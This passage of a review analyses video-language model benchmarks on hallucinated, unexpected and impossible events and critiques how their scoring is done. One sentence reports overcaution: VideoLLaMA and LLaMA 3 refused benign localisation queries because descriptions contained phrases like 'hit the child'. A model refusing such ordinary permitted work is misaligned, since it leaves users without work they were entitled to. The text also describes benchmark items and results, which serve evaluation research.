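The omission figure is weak evidence that the models are biased toward coherent stories, because the videos contain about six events each and any short summary will leave something out. The variation in errors with the similarity and position of the inserted clip is stronger evidence. Errors also increased when models received fewer frames. This would happen if models fill gaps with a likely story, but a model without that bias would also miss more with fewer frames.

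Lee and colleagues tested invented steps more directly. They wrote 306 events that would fit a video's story but did not happen, and paired each with a real event from the same video. A model had to accept the real event and reject the invented one.

### Expectation or a habit of saying "yes"?

A model that answers "yes" whenever a question names an event will seem biased toward reporting expected events even if it isn't. The paired questions in UNSCENE and *NOAH* guard against this. *EventHallusion* has no such safeguard, so this tendency may explain some of its lowest yes-or-no scores. MoHallBench's reversed wording separates models that say "yes" to everything from those that consistently claim the action happened.

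The table shows how often four models answered "yes" about sports clips with the final step removed.

| Model | "Does the video show" the final step? | "Does the video show no one" doing it? |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 99.2% | 10.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Tarsier2 | 52.3% | 12.4% |
| Always correct | 0% | 100% |

MiniCPM-V answered "yes" to both questions about nearly every clip, so we can tell almost nothing from its answers about what it recognized in the video. Averaging the two wordings hides this, because MiniCPM-V was almost always wrong on the first and almost always right on the second. Its average was 48.7%, the highest accuracy of all ten models on the shortened clips. Chen and colleagues also report that its two answers were consistent with each other only 9.1% of the time.

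InternVL3's errors are different. It answered yes when asked whether the video showed the landing and no when asked whether it showed no one landing, so it reported the missing step under both wordings. Qwen2.5-VL never answered yes to the "no one" version, even for clips in which it had correctly answered that the step did not occur. It may have misinterpreted the awkward question "Does the video show no one landing?"

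Even consistent answers like InternVL3's could come from a tendency to accept any action named in a question. To rule that out, a tester has to keep the wording fixed and vary how plausible the absent action is. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL. The model clearly doesn't agree to everything, since it rejected the absent action at least 97.6% of the time when that action was more distantly related to the real one. When the two were closely related, it rejected the absent action only 44.7% of the time under the ordinary wording.

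The diving clips show the same thing. The researchers stopped the videos at different points before the diver entered the water and asked whether they showed the entry. Qwen3-VL correctly answered "no" for 80.7% of clips that stopped a tenth of the way through, 13.9% at three tenths and 0.1% at the halfway point. A fixed tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this drop, because neither the question nor the correct answer changed.

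The evidence that errors increase with co-occurrence frequency is good for objects but mixed for scenes. Chen and colleagues sorted the absent actions into four groups by how often they occurred with the object or scene. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on object actions fell from 70.8% in the least frequent group to 27.1% in the most frequent with the ordinary wording, and from 43.8% to 18.8% with the reversed wording. (Judging by the percentages, each of these groups probably had only about 48 clips.) For scenes, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 47.6% with the ordinary wording but rose slightly, from 43.0% to 49.6%, with the reversed wording.

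Qwen3-VL was more likely to invent an action that people do everywhere, such as picking something up, than one typical of the particular object or scene. Among absent actions that were frequent for their object, it was right 67.3% of the time when PMI was high and 30.3% when it was low. For scenes, the figures were 66.6% and 41.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that distinctive actions require stronger visual confirmation. Incomplete labels could also explain the difference. People pick things up and put them down all the time, and if annotators didn't record every instance, some of the answers counted as errors would be correct.

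## What happens when a familiar scene takes an unexpected turn?

If a clip of a dive ends before the diver reaches the water, a model that reports a splash describes something the clip doesn't show, but it is right about what the diver did next. If the clip continues and shows the diver slipping off the board, a model that reports a normal dive is wrong about what happened. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) introduced Oops!, a dataset of 20,338 real clips of unintentional actions like this, collected from "fail" compilations on YouTube.

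People in ordinary action datasets are usually competent, as Epstein and colleagues point out, so a model trained on those datasets learns mostly from successful actions. In a fail video, a familiar activity starts normally and then goes wrong, so the opening suggests a different outcome from the one that occurs. For example, someone tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea.

Epstein and colleagues split the compilations into single scenes and kept those 3 to 30 seconds long. In each labelled clip, three online workers marked when the failure began, and their marks typically differed by about half a second.

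### Before, during and after

*Black Swan* takes its clips from the Oops! test set and uses these marks to build a benchmark called BlackSwanSuite. If the failure starts t seconds into a clip that lasts L seconds, the three parts are

Before = 0 to 0.8t

During = 0.8t to 0.8L

After = 0.8L to L

If the accident in a ten-second clip begins at 5 seconds, the first part covers the first 4 seconds, the second part runs from second 4 to second 8 and contains the event, and the third part shows the outcome in the last 2 seconds. The first part ends one second before the accident begins to avoid revealing what will happen.

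There are three tasks. In Forecaster, the model receives only the first part of the clip and predicts what happens next. In Detective, it receives only the beginning and the end and has to work out what happened in between. In Reporter, it receives the whole clip and has to identify or describe what happened.

To create the questions, a worker went through each clip in the same three stages. After watching the first part, the worker wrote three guesses about what would happen next. In the example from the instructions, one skateboarder is close behind another, and the guesses are that they collide and lose balance, that the one behind steers around the other, and that they collide and hit a car. The worker then watched the ending, marked which guesses were still possible and replaced the rest. Finally, the worker watched the whole clip, checked the guesses again and wrote a description of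 what happened.

The refuted guesses became the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions. They work well because each seemed plausible to a person who had watched the same opening. A model that relies on the opening and not on the event should also rate them as likely.

Each question has three options, but some clips had too few refuted guesses to fill them. For those clips, LLaVA-Video, an open model, described the first part of the clip, and GPT-4o rewrote the description in the style of the other options. This affects 1,048 of the 3,825 multiple-choice questions. A model can often reject such an option because it leaves out the accident, which takes a different skill from rejecting a plausible accident that didn't happen.

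### The pillow and the Christmas tree

*Black Swan* reports how six models answered four questions about a clip in which a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman.

The Detective multiple-choice question depends on working out that the woman falls to the ground but the man doesn't. All six models got it wrong. For the Detective yes-or-no question, a model has to notice that the tree has been knocked down. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got this wrong, while two open models, VideoLLaMA 2 and VideoChat2, got it right. (With only two possible answers, they may have been lucky.)

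The models then received the whole clip. They failed to reject a description made false by the phrase "hits the other person". Yet all six chose the correct description from three options. A model can do this just by rating one description as more likely than the others, so it could still wrongly accept that the pillow hit the woman.

That belief would fit a learned expectation, since people swinging pillows near each other are usually having a pillow fight. But the models may also have missed the pillow's path. GPT-4o received ten frames from each part of a clip, about three per second for a clip of typical length, and a pillow can travel far in a third of a second.

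### Models against people

The researchers ran the two commercial models in October and November 2024, so these scores are now history.

| Model | Detective, multiple choice | Reporter, multiple choice | Detective, yes/no | Reporter, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 29.9% | 51.6% | 63.0% | 44.3% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 53.5% | 53.2% | 57.7% | 54.1% |
| VILA-1.5 | 51.8% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 50.6% |
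| LLaVA-Video-7B | 55.9% | 69.6% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 71.0% | 63.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 79.3% | 62.4% | 60.1% |
| People | 90.0% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |

The Reporter scores matter most here because the model sees the whole clip, and GPT-4o still judged only 60.1% of the yes-or-no descriptions correctly. In Detective, the decisive moment is hidden, so it is sensible for a model to rely on what usually happens.

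GPT-4o did slightly worse on Reporter's yes-or-no questions than on Detective's, even though it was given more of the clip. People improved from 85.3% on Detective to 92.0% on Reporter. But Detective's descriptions are guesses that people made after watching only the opening, while Reporter's come from people who had also watched the ending. Even the false descriptions in Reporter therefore tend to fit the beginning and end of the clip and be wrong only about the middle, which probably makes them harder to reject.

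VideoChat2's results show how much the question format matters. It nearly tied for first on Detective's yes-or-no questions but scored below chance on the multiple-choice ones, partly because the researchers couldn't match 35.4% of its responses to an option. Unlike pair accuracy, the yes-or-no scores don't show whether a model simply favored one answer.

A larger model did better only on multiple-choice questions. On a fifth of the questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video scored 59.9% on Detective and 74.9% on Reporter, about 4 to 5 points above the 7-billion-parameter version's scores on the full set. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 56.9% and 54.5%, slightly below the smaller version.

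Results for free-text answers were less clear. In Forecaster, human raters gave GPT-4o's predictions 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and people's 3.38, but a prediction only had to be plausible. In Detective, people scored 4.11 and GPT-4o 3.41. In Reporter, people scored 4.40 with answers averaging 21 words, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.25 with answers averaging 111 words. A long answer can be largely correct and still leave out the main event. In one clip, a monkey takes a plastic bag and leaves within two seconds, and every model failed to report it.

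Newer work has developed two of these tasks further. *RiskCueBench* (2026) requires a model to anticipate danger from early cues in 1,648 videos of protests, car crashes, arson and cruise-ship collisions. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) tests whether a model revises a conclusion about a video when new evidence strengthens or weakens it.

### Events that people also failed to guess

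In about a fifth of the clips, the worker's guesses still fit after the ending was revealed, but the middle showed that all of them were false. GPT-4o scored 57.0% on the Detective multiple-choice questions about these clips and 67.1% on the rest. The other five models also did worse on them, by 4.5 to 8.7 points. The researchers suggest that models may struggle with highly unpredictable events.

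This comparison has a problem because, going by the published procedure, the option marked correct in the Detective questions for these clips describes something that didn't happen. The correct option is a guess that fits the beginning and end of the clip, and the worker later found every such guess to be false. GPT-4o's 57.0% therefore measures how often it agreed with a person's reasonable but mistaken guess. That is a fair test of inference from limited evidence, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o recognises a very surprising event.

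### How much does the gap mean?

*Black Swan* gives two accounts of its human baseline. In the main text, one expert answered 150 questions for each format. In the appendix, two students from the lab answered 100 multiple-choice and 150 yes-or-no questions, and the higher score counted. Either sample is large enough to show a gap this wide, since a score of 92% on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points and GPT-4o was 32 points behind. But the baseline represents careful experts, and taking the better of two scores raises it a little.

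The answer key also depends on one worker per clip. Two students checked 60 clips and rated the workers' answers 9.6 out of 10 for correctness, but found some mistakes. For example, one worker rejected a correct claim that a car hit the sidewalk.

A bigger concern is that *Black Swan* reports no blind test, in which models answer the questions without seeing the video. In the Reporter task, the correct option may be an account a worker wrote after watching the whole video, while the wrong ones are guesses or rewritten captions. If the true accounts tend to be more specific, a model could sometimes pick them without using the video. The researchers note that style and word choice may influence models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

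The researchers acknowledge that some models may have trained on similar clips. That would probably raise their scores, so it can't explain why they score so far below people.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from learned expectations. BlackSwanSuite has no ordinary clips for comparison, so GPT-4o's errors may reflect a general difficulty with checking details in video. Separate experiments with human-written captions suggest that missed visual evidence is part of the problem. Accidents are also expected in fail videos, so a model that had learned how such videos usually end could correctly predict a fall from the shaky camera and the trampoline alone. Pairing each clip with a similar one that ends uneventfully would show whether a model does this.

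*SPIKE-RL*, which introduces a method for giving a model more frames from surprising moments, reports some newer scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, scored 67.2% on BlackSwanSuite with ordinary frame sampling. The older models' scores in the same comparison indicate that this is the Reporter multiple-choice test on the half of the benchmark whose answers are hidden. On that half, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 70.4% and GPT-4o 78.5%, so the newer model was no better. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B is far smaller than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so its score is a poor guide to how they would do.

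### Finding the moment

A model might describe an accident badly because it can't locate its start in the clip. Epstein and colleagues tested this by training action classifiers to label one-second stretches of video as intended action, unintended action or the transition between them. They then ran each classifier along every clip and took the stretch with the highest transition score as the predicted start of the accident.

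The best network, pretrained on the labelled actions in Kinetics, located the failure within one second of the marked time in 75.9% of clips. A person did so in 88.0%, and a fixed guess near the middle of every clip did so in 53.1%. The networks did worst when the cause was something in the surroundings, such as ice, or a sudden intervention, such as a bird swooping in.

*UAL-Bench* (Abdullah, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar task for video-language models. A model receives a clip with a description of the unusual activity and has to give the activity's start and end times. The benchmark has three sets of videos: 1,589 clips from Oops!, 172 humorous clips from *FunQA*, and 75 longer videos of children showing repetitive behaviours associated with autism. In the Oops! set, the description already includes what went wrong, so a model only has to find the event, and expecting the usual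 outcome can't mislead it.

The standard measure compares the predicted stretch of time with the true one:

Overlap score = seconds that both stretches share / seconds that either stretch covers

Suppose an accident starts at second 3 of an eight-second clip and continues to the end. A model that answers "0 to 8" gets an overlap score of 0.625, because the accident fills five of those eight seconds. Abdullah and colleagues included this answer as a baseline. The table shows how often each method reached an overlap score of at least 0.5.

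| Videos | Best model | Always answering "the whole clip" |
|---|---|---|
| Oops! clips | 20.8% | 64.9% |
| Repetitive behaviours | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Humorous clips | 9.3% | 58.7% |

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the overlap score is unreliable for short clips, especially with a low threshold. Part of the problem is specific to the Oops! clips, which had no marked end times, so the researchers assumed that every accident lasted until the end of the clip. This assumption favors the answer "the whole clip". But the baseline also won on the longer videos, where the models were simply inaccurate.

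An alternative to scoring overlap is to add up the errors in the predicted start and end times. If an event lasts from second 3 to second 4, the predictions "4 to 5" and "20 to 21" both have an overlap score of zero. Their total errors are 2 and 34 seconds, so the first correctly scores as much better.

The start times alone are more informative. On the Oops! clips, VideoLLaMA came within one second of the correct start time in 16.1% of cases, about the same as random guessing at 15.3%. Abdullah and colleagues reached 39.3% by having one model describe one frame per second and giving the timed descriptions to a language model, LLaMA 3. A person reached 72.5%. On the humorous clips, VideoChat2 did best, with 50.0%. In a published example, it placed the funny moment at the start of the clip without giving a reason. If it often answered that way, its score may reflect when the jokes begin more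 than what it recognised.

The human figure of 72.5% is lower than Epstein and colleagues' 88.0% because the scoring differs. Epstein and colleagues accepted an answer close to any of the three workers' marks, while Abdullah and colleagues used only the earliest. Abdullah and colleagues still list one of the original Oops! classifiers beside their own results. Because the two scores follow different rules, that classifier appears to beat people by 36.6% to 25.2% when answers must fall within a quarter of a second of a mark.

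VideoLLaMA and LLaMA 3 sometimes refused to answer because a description contained phrases such as "hit the child", a failure unrelated to vision. Further training on 3,778 Oops! clips reduced VideoLLaMA's overlap scores. Abdullah and colleagues blame the model's design, which gives it eight frames from each clip but no information about when they occurred.

Newer models can also do badly when asked directly about surprise. In *SPIKE-RL*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to judge whether each sampled frame was surprising, and it located the failure to within one second in only 9.6% of Oops! clips. Epstein and colleagues put chance at 25.9%. (*SPIKE-RL* gives 2.6% for chance, which must be a mistake, because it also gives 6.8% for the stricter quarter-second test.) When the researchers instead measured how much each new frame changed the model's predictions about what would happen next, the same model located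 the failure in 67.3% of clips. So the model did respond to the unexpected event, even though its direct answers didn't show it.

### Explaining the surprise

*FunQA* requires models to explain why a clip is funny, creative or seemingly impossible. In one clip, a woman claps two pot lids together while three other people try to avoid them. Two dodge the lids, and the third gets hit three times. The joke depends on the contrast with the two who dodged, and on recognising that this is a game, so an accurate description of the blows doesn't explain it.

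For each clip, the model has to locate the surprising moment, describe the events and explain the surprise. Over 50 students wrote the original answers in Chinese. GPT-3.5 then translated them and generated reworded versions, so the benchmark has far fewer independent question-and-answer pairs than its total of 312,000. Telling the model to explain why a video is humorous also reveals that something unusual happens in it.

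The researchers compared *FunQA* with NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos. They tested GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and ran GPT-4 without the video as a blind test.

| Model | NExT-QA | *FunQA*, all multiple choice | *FunQA*, explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, four frames | 80% | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-4, no video | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

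Without the video, GPT-4 could guess many of the answers about everyday videos but hardly any of the explanations. Adding frames improved the score by 36 points on NExT-QA but only 16 on the explanations. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4V's difficulty with counter-intuitive reasoning.

Four frames may not have been enough, however. The clips average 19 seconds, so the frames were about five seconds apart. In a separate test, ten people looked at eight frames from each of 120 clips, then watched the full clips. On average, they judged the frames insufficient for 86% of the clips. GPT-4V had half as many frames, so its 39% reflects missing footage as well as any weakness in reasoning.

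GPT-4 graded the explanations that models wrote by comparing them with the human answers. The best of the original models scored 35.0 out of 100 for humour, 17.7 for creative performances and 47.5 for magic tricks. The researchers suggest that creative performances were hardest because the other two types often show daily life, which appears in the models' training data. They also warn that GPT-4 could give the same text different scores.

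A model can recognise parts of a scene and still miss the point. In one video, someone pulls a sock with three holes over a cat's head, making the cat look like a person in a mask. Video-ChatGPT, an open model from 2023, mentioned the mask and the cat's annoyance, but not the sock or the resemblance to a person.

Later scores on *FunQA* are much higher, but they may not be comparable with earlier ones. *SPIKE-RL* reports a score of 66.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lists older models at 17.9 and 7.7. These older scores are identical to the grades GPT-4 originally gave two early models' descriptions of humorous clips. *SPIKE-RL* uses its own grading method, so some of the apparent improvement may come from more lenient grading.

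## Can models recognise a near miss or an impossible event?

A low score on fail videos or comic clips could mean that a model expected the usual outcome, or that it is bad at following video. Matched pairs help separate these explanations, because the model also has to judge an ordinary clip of the same scene. PriorPair, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that includes the ball and the dominoes, has 828 such pairs, with 660 used for training and 168 for testing.

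### Impossible events and possible ones

In 626 of the pairs, one clip shows a possible event and the other an impossible one, and the model has to judge whether each clip is physically valid. In one pair, a basket comes down over a ball on a table. When the basket lifts, the ball is still there in one clip and gone in the other. Other impossible clips show a vase shattering before it falls, a quail turning into a rooster as it walks, and a campfire burning under water.

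In the other 202 pairs, both clips are physically possible, but a named event happens in only one of them. Of these, 110 are near misses, such as a golf ball that rolls alongside the hole or a hammer that stops just short of the glass. The remaining 92 show "consequence arrest", which means contact without its usual result, such as a cup that drops onto a concrete block and bounces.

The table shows how many test pairs some of the models got right, worked out from the published percentages.

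| Model | Impossible events (127 pairs) | Near misses (22 pairs) | Consequence arrest (19 pairs) | Pair accuracy, all 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 5 | 8 | 32.74% |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 7 | 10 | 30.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 | 7 | 9 | 22.02% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 5 | 5 | 13 | 13.69% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 13.10% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6.55% |
| Coin flips, on average | 32 | 5.5 | 5 | 25% |

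Three-quarters of the test pairs concern impossible events, so the overall score is a weak measure of how well models recognise near misses. VideoLLaMA3 scored very poorly overall, but it got more consequence-arrest pairs right than either commercial model.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of impossible event. GPT-4o got 8 of 10 pairs right when something changed its identity, but none of the 9 in which something appeared or vanished. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 6 of the 10 and none of the 9. One possible reason is that a changed object stays on screen, such as a rooster where a quail should be, while a vanished ball leaves only an empty table, which looks normal. This explanation is a guess, because each group has so few pairs.

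### Is 31% better than guessing?

Each PriorPair question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get both clips right in 25% of pairs, or 42 of the 168. GPT-4o got both right in 52. The 95% Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for a percentage based on a limited sample, is about 24% to 38% for GPT-4o and 26% to 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score is therefore only just distinguishable from random guessing, and GPT-4o's is not.

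But coin flips are an unusually good way of answering without the video. Suppose a model pays no attention to the clip and gives the unexpected verdict ("physically invalid" or "did not occur") with probability q. Its chance of getting both clips right is

(1 − q) × q

This peaks at 25%, when q is one half. A model that rarely gives the unexpected verdict would score far lower if it ignored the video, so it can score well under 25% and still be using information from the video.

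InternVL2.5 judged 98.8% of the ordinary clips correctly, but only 13.1% of the unexpected ones. If all its errors were wrong verdicts rather than unreadable answers, it judged 1.2% of the ordinary clips and 13.1% of the unexpected ones to be unexpected, or about 7.1% overall. A model that gave that verdict at the same overall rate, regardless of what the clip showed, would get at most 0.929 × 0.071, or 6.6%, of the pairs right, whereas InternVL2.5 got 13.1%. So it does respond to the unexpected events, but it has a strong bias towards judging clips ordinary.

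Zhao and colleagues also tested the same model on IntPhys 2, a set of computer-made scenes that are either possible or impossible. The model showed no sign of telling the two apart. It labelled 93.5% of the possible scenes as possible, and did the same for 93.1% of the impossible ones.

### Seven near misses out of 22

Among models not trained on PriorPair, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored highest on near misses, each getting 7 of 22 pairs right (31.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 53%). This result is consistent with guessing, but also with an ability to handle half of all near misses. The two-pair gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to show that GPT-4o is better at recognising near misses.

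With only 22 pairs, a model would have to get at least 10 right for its interval to lie entirely above 25%. Only one did, a version of InternVL2.5 that Zhao and colleagues trained on PriorPair's training set. Flash-VStream, an older open model, got none right. Coin flips would score zero about once in 560 attempts, so the model probably gave the same verdict to both clips in most pairs (or gave verdicts the scoring program couldn't read).

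Near misses seem harder than consequence arrest. As released, the ten models averaged 18% on near-miss pairs and 36% on consequence-arrest pairs, and eight of the ten did better on consequence arrest. This may be because the evidence in a near miss is visible for less time. An intact cup is still intact in the final frame, but the gap between a foot and a ball may be clear in only one or two of the 16 frames.

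The figures so far don't show that any ordinary model can reliably distinguish a near miss from the contact it resembles, but 22 pairs are too few to show that a particular model can't. A few hundred near-miss pairs would be enough to decide the question, and testing could start with the 88 in the training set for any model that hasn't trained on them.

### A normal beginning, an impossible middle

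TheaterBench is much larger, but it covers only strange events. Its 984 clips begin and end normally, with something impossible in between. In one, a tiny hand comes out of a foam dart in flight. Tong and colleagues took 659 eight-second clips from Veo 3.1 and 325 ten-second clips from Sora 2. For each clip, a model answers the four-option perception, common-sense and combined questions described earlier.

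| Model | Perception | Common sense | Combined | Flexibility score | Flexibility score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% | 81.8% | 75.5% | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 96.8% | 69.3% | 54.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 30.6% | 70.9% | 51.1% | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 32.7% | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 70.3% | 28.5% | 19.6% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
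| LLaVA-Video | 72.6% | 27.7% | 10.8% | 1.0 | 2.6 |

(The last column is a calculation from the three accuracies.)

InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-Video make opposite errors. InternVL3.5 usually picks the option that fits common sense, so it might report that the dart hit its target. LLaVA-Video usually picks the option that matches the video, even when instructed to ignore the video.

InternVL3.5 probably recognised some of the impossible events, even though its 28.8% on perception is close to the 25% expected from random choice among four options. Tong and colleagues checked the questions with a text-only model, so the wording favours the ordinary outcome. A model that relied on the text alone should therefore score much lower than 25% on perception.

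LLaVA-Video's two main scores, 72.6% and 27.7%, add up to almost exactly 100%, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer to both questions. The two questions share their options, so a model that ignores the instruction and picks either the impossible event or the ordinary one will get one question right and the other wrong. VideoChat-Flash's scores add up to 98.8%, and those of Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model, to 102.9%. Tong and colleagues note that models often responded in much the same way under either instruction, though the totals can't prove that the answers were identical.

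If so, LLaVA-Video recognises most impossible events but does not follow the instruction, so its problem is not specific to impossible events. For someone who wants a record of what a camera captured, this fault is far less serious than InternVL3.5's.

Gemini 3 Flash did best on perception and on the combined question. It scored 13.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on perception but 15 points lower on common sense. It recognised more of the strange events, but was worse at ignoring them when asked to.

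Tong and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary videos, and every model answered at least 93.5% of the perception questions about them correctly. That suggests the models could cope with the format, but it doesn't show that they watched these videos closely, because the usual outcome was also the correct answer. People scored 100% on everything, which reflects how the researchers selected the items.

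### What the flexibility score adds

Tong and colleagues measure a model's flexibility as the percentage of clips on which it gets all three answers right, out of those on which it gets at least one right. They treat a score below 50 as a sign that the model can't balance visual evidence against prior knowledge. But any model that makes a fair number of mistakes will get a low score, whatever causes them.

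To test this, suppose a model's errors on the three questions have nothing to do with one another. With accuracies P, C and B on the perception, common-sense and combined questions, the expected score is

100 × P × C × B / [1 − (1 − P)(1 − C)(1 − B)]

For Gemini 3 Flash, the numerator is 0.877 × 0.818 × 0.755, or 0.542. The chance of getting all three wrong is 0.123 × 0.182 × 0.245, or about 0.005, so the denominator is 0.995. Dividing gives 54.5%, almost the same as the reported 55.0%, so the model's flexibility score adds no information beyond its three accuracies.

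InternVL3.5 scored 2.6, and would have scored 7.1 if its errors were independent. Its three accuracies alone would therefore put it far below 50, and only the remaining 4.5 points could reflect a conflict between seeing and knowing. All nine models outside the Gemini family scored lower than they would have with independent errors, as would happen if a model gave the same answer to both questions that share options. The threshold of 50 doesn't detect this shortfall, because a model with independent errors and equal accuracy on every question would pass at about 79% accuracy and fail below that. A better measure would report the gap between the actual score and the score expected from independent errors.

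### Questions that give the answer away

TheaterBench and PriorPair appeared in 2026. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025), shows why the questions need such careful wording. It examines whether video generators can follow prompts for impossible scenes and whether video models can understand the results. Its benchmark, IPV-Bench, has 14 categories and includes scenes that defy biology as well as physics.

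Motamed and colleagues ran their blind test on the multiple-choice questions from its physics category. GPT-4o scored 51.2%, as mentioned earlier, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 46%, while guessing would give 20%. They point out that each question has one plausible answer and four implausible ones, and that the prompts make a model more likely to choose an implausible one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always rejected the plausible answer and guessed among the other four would be right only 25% of the time. To reach 51.2%, GPT-4o must have used another clue, perhaps the order of the options or the wording of the correct one. Motamed and colleagues attribute the score to both language and position, but their test doesn't separate the two.

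Scores on these questions are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that got 60% right with the video could have got most of those answers from the text. Motamed and colleagues used the clips for training instead, and built ImplausiBench for testing. Its questions offer as many plausible descriptions as implausible ones, and either kind can be correct, so preferring strange answers no longer helps.

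When people scored the models' open-ended answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on all 150 real videos but only 41.3% of the impossible ones. GPT-4o was correct on 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the impossible ones, Qwen2.5-VL on 96.7% and 18.7%, and LLaVA-NeXT, an open model from 2024, on 98.7% and 3.3%.

Motamed and colleagues report accuracy on real and impossible videos separately, but the two scores still limit what the pair accuracy can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the real videos, so the share of pairs in which it got both versions right equals its accuracy on the impossible ones, 41.3%. For GPT-4o, that share is between 17.4% and 32.7%. These scores aren't comparable with PriorPair's, because here a model also had to say what was wrong with the clip. In both tests, though, models rarely doubt a real video and usually accept an impossible one.

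When LLaVA-NeXT only had to label each video as plausible or implausible, it caught 10% of the impossible ones. Its low score on describing violations therefore probably comes from missing them rather than from noticing them and describing them badly.

### A hard test that is hard to read

For *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), five experts wrote 141 prompts designed to produce abnormal events, and seven generators turned them into 987 videos. Experts wrote the questions after watching the generated clips. In one clip, a watermelon explodes when shot and then comes back together. The tested models failed to recognise this as implausible, and some gave answers that fit what a watermelon normally does.

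Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best of the 20 models, got 51.4% of the test questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.8% and GPT-4o 45.5%.

These scores are low partly by design, because the experts looked for details on which models' answers would differ from people's. The questions also cover much more than impossible events. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered only 54.6% of the counting questions correctly, barely better than its overall score, and a model can miscount objects for reasons unrelated to learned expectations. *VideoHallu* is good evidence that models make many mistakes about generated video, but weaker evidence of why they make them.

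Its results also suggest that extra training in reasoning about video may not help. Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1 are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with such training, and neither beat the original model's score of 51.0%. When asked about a clip of a falling feather and rock, VideoChat-R1 recited Galileo's textbook demonstration, which didn't match what happened in the clip. Li and colleagues conclude that short answers work better than step-by-step ones. Video-R1 did score higher with short answers (50.8%) than with reasoning (48.3%), but VideoChat-R1 did slightly better with reasoning (45.3% against 44.2%).

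### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, covering 20 model configurations that include Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025 and the open Qwen3.5 family from February 2026. The benchmark has 3,470 questions about more than 1,400 videos, in four main tasks. A model has to judge whether a video is plausible, assign an anomaly to one of nine categories, pick the right description of it from a list, and explain it in its own words.

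The table averages the published scores for two groups of anomalies. In one group, something is wrong with an object or creature itself, such as a changing shape. In the other, ordinary things interact in an impossible way.

| Model | Plausible or not | Category | Description | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 51.4 | 77.9 | 69.6 |
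| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 55.6 | 83.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 56.5 | 88.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.0 | 43.0 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| People | not given | not given | 96.0 | 81.4 |

(The plausibility column is plain accuracy. The category and description scores weight every type of anomaly equally, and a language model graded the explanations out of 100.)

This is the most encouraging result for newer models. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on every task, as it did on TheaterBench's perception question, and Qwen3.5 does about as well. GPT-4o's results are no longer a good guide to what video models can do.

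The plausibility scores probably overstate how well models recognise impossible events, however. All the implausible videos were generated, and all the plausible ones are real footage that the researchers matched to them by content. A model could therefore score well by detecting generated video, without identifying anything impossible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generation artefacts may explain some of the differences between models. Generators have also improved, so a newer model could have an advantage because it was trained on more of their output. PriorPair has less of this problem, since many of its impossible clips are edited from real ones, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5.

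Liu and colleagues conclude that models can detect an anomaly before they can attribute or explain it. Their main evidence is the models' low category scores, which are hard to trust because human annotators agreed only moderately on the nine categories. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable alternatives. The explanation scores don't show much of a lag. The same judge gave people's explanations only 81.4, so Gemini 3 Flash reached 89% of the human score on explanations, compared with 87% on descriptions.

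Individual models can also fail for reasons unrelated to physics. GLM-4.6V, a large open model, averaged 21.5 on descriptions but 65.0 on explanations, even though choosing a description should be easier than writing an explanation. When Liu and colleagues switched on its reasoning mode, its description score rose to 75.8. It had presumably understood many of the videos already but had trouble with the multiple-choice format. With reasoning on, however, Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on plausibility fell from 88.0% to 83.7%.

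Models did worst on the cases most like a near miss. On impossible interactions that a viewer can judge only by following movement across frames, they averaged 59.9 for descriptions and 53.0 for explanations, compared with 69.4 and 60.3 when one frame was enough. In one clip, a machine keeps pouring coffee but the level in the cup never rises. Models described the pouring but either missed that the level stayed the same or gave a wrong reason for it.

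### Noticing without a hint

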